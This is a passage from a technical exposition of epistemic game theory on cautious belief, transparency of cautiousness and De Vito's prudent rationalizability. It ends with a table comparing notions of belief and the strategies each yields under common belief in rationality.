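Under cautious belief, unlike under assumption, Ann does not have to keep adding levels after Bob's strategies have stopped changing. From some order on, the sets in the hierarchy all involve the same strategies of Bob's, so if Ann cautiously believes that he meets every order, she cautiously believes all of those sets at the same level. In the model of Game 3, type a₂ believes at its first level that Bob meets every order from 2 on, and it needs its second level only to take L into account.

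The canonical structure, which contains all the hierarchies that types can generate, is complete, continuous and terminal. Common cautious belief is therefore possible in a structure where common assumption is not. However, completeness alone does not guarantee that common cautious belief is possible. For every game in which each player has at least two strategies, Catonini and De Vito construct a complete and continuous structure in which no state satisfies common cautious belief, although any finite number of orders of cautious belief is possible.

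A complete structure contains every belief about its own types, but it may leave out some belief hierarchies. Amanda Friedenberg and H. Jerome Keisler found the same problem for ordinary probabilities, where compactness and continuity together prevent it. That solution doesn't work here, for the reason given earlier, so the theorem must assume terminality directly. This assumption is a real restriction, but it concerns which beliefs players can hold, whereas the possibility of common assumption also depends on how the modeler chooses the open sets.

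### Transparency of cautiousness

In the canonical structure, a cautious player may still suspect that the other is not cautious. Catonini and De Vito therefore ask what follows if caution is *transparent*, meaning that both players are cautious and have common certain belief that they are. Certain belief is another name for full belief, so transparency of cautiousness is common full belief in both players' caution.

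The only difference is the definition of caution. The standard definition requires Ann to deem each of Bob's choices possible with each type of his that she considers. In the model above, a₂ considers both b₁ and b₂ but deems only one choice possible for each, so it is cautious only in Catonini and De Vito's sense. All four types are cautious in this sense, so caution is transparent in the model.

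In a terminal structure, rationality, transparency of cautiousness and common cautious belief in both again yield exactly the iteratively admissible strategies. One can also remove all careless types, and the types that believe in them, from the structure. The same common full belief in caution can therefore yield permissibility when combined with primary belief in rationality, or iterated admissibility when combined with cautious belief in rationality.

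Neither assumption nor weak assumption allows this in every game. In Battigalli's original game, iterated admissibility leaves D for Ann. She can justify D with the belief used for Perea's version of assumption. Its first measure makes C and R equally likely, and its second adds L and makes R more likely than C. If she is certain that Bob is cautious, every play of C or R is rational, since he always gets 1 from either. She cautiously believes that he is rational, because her first measure covers both strategies. But she does not weakly assume that he is rational, because her second measure changes the odds between them. To justify D under weak assumption, she would have to attribute some of the probability of R to Bob not being cautious.

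Transparency can change the prediction in a small type structure. Catonini and De Vito give an example based on this game:

| | ℓ | r |
|---|---|---|
| d | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| m | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| u | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In their structure, common cautious belief in cautious rationality leads to m and ℓ, while the version with transparency leads to u and r. The predictions can differ in this way if m is rational only for types of Ann that have doubts about Bob's caution. When those types are included, Bob must consider m before d, so he chooses ℓ. When transparency excludes them, he can expect u and consider d next, so he chooses r. If Ann expects r, she prefers u. In any type structure, both conditions lead to self-admissible sets.

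### Cautious strong belief in sequential games

*Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (De Vito, 2025) extends cautious belief to games in which players move in turn. Prudent rationalizability is a cautious version of Pearce's extensive-form procedure. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper introduced prudent rationalizability for games with unawareness, where players may discover new actions during play.

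Heifetz and colleagues' 2021 definition uses ordinary conditional probabilities. At each step, a strategy survives if it is optimal at every node under suitable beliefs. At any node that the opponent's surviving strategies can reach, these beliefs must give positive probability to all the surviving strategies that reach it and to no others. A belief that justifies a strategy at one step may therefore fail the conditions of the step before, as in Halpern and Pass's first account. Heifetz and colleagues left open whether one could define the concept by narrowing down the players' beliefs instead.

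De Vito models beliefs with conditional probabilities that can be infinitesimal. At each node, Ann has a probability measure on Bob's strategies that could have led there, and the usual rules of conditional probability connect these measures. She cautiously believes an event if its complement is infinitely less likely than each strategy in the event. She *c-strongly believes* it if she cautiously believes it at the start and at every later node consistent with it. At each step of De Vito's procedure, a player's strategy must be optimal at every node, given beliefs with which the player c-strongly believes all the sets of the opponent's strategies from earlier steps.

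In Game 4, II is not optimal for a cautious Ann. Suppose Bob gives O, IO and II probabilities of 1 − ε − ε², ε and ε², where ε is infinitesimal. If Ann continues, the probability of IO becomes 1/(1 + ε) and that of II becomes ε/(1 + ε). Bob still considers II infinitely less likely than IO, so he stops, and Ann stops at once if she expects this. With ordinary conditional probabilities, Bob could be certain of IO after Ann continues only if he gave II probability zero, but with infinitesimals he can remain cautious because II keeps a positive probability.

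De Vito proves that n steps of this procedure give the same strategies as n rounds of iterated admissibility and n steps of the 2021 definition. The game tree therefore affects the reasoning behind prudent rationalizability but not the strategies that result. The reasoning follows the best-rationalization principle, as under strong belief, but the sophistication players attribute to each other now includes caution. De Vito takes this to assume implicitly that caution is transparent, so if Ann's play surprises Bob, he gives up his belief about how far she reasons before he concludes that she is careless.

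These results concern only beliefs about strategies. An epistemic foundation would also need types, to state what Bob believes about Ann's conditional beliefs and to derive the procedure from common c-strong belief. In November 2025, De Vito described a canonical model for such hierarchies of beliefs as work in progress and proposed the theorem about transparency of cautiousness as the starting point.

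### The notions of belief compared

The table compares these notions with those from earlier sections. A notion depends on topology if a different choice of open sets of types can change whether a player believes an event in that sense. The last column gives the choices that follow when belief in rationality holds at every order, together with the form of caution each theory uses.

| Notion of belief | Passes to larger events? | Depends on topology? | Choices under the common version |
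|---|---|---|---|
| Full belief | Yes | No | All choices if the game has an equilibrium in which both players randomize over all their strategies; otherwise no type qualifies |
| Primary belief (weak belief) | Yes | No | Permissible |
| Assumption | No | Yes | A self-admissible set; iteratively admissible in complete structures where it is possible |
| Weak assumption | No | No | Iteratively admissible in rich structures |
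| "All I know" | No | No, but it depends on the language | Iteratively admissible level by level; generally no state satisfies every level |
| Probability-one belief in event-rationality | Yes | No | Permissible in complete, continuous and compact structures |
| Validated belief in event-rationality | Only if the larger event adds no strategies | No | Iteratively admissible in complete, continuous and compact structures |
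| Strategic assumption | No | No | Comprehensively rationalizable in the universal type space |
| Cautious belief | Only if the larger event adds no strategies | No | A self-admissible set; iteratively admissible in terminal structures |
| Strong belief | No | No | Extensive-form rationalizable in structures with every conditional belief |
| c-strong belief | No | No, since it concerns only strategies | Iteratively admissible by De Vito's procedure, which does not use types |
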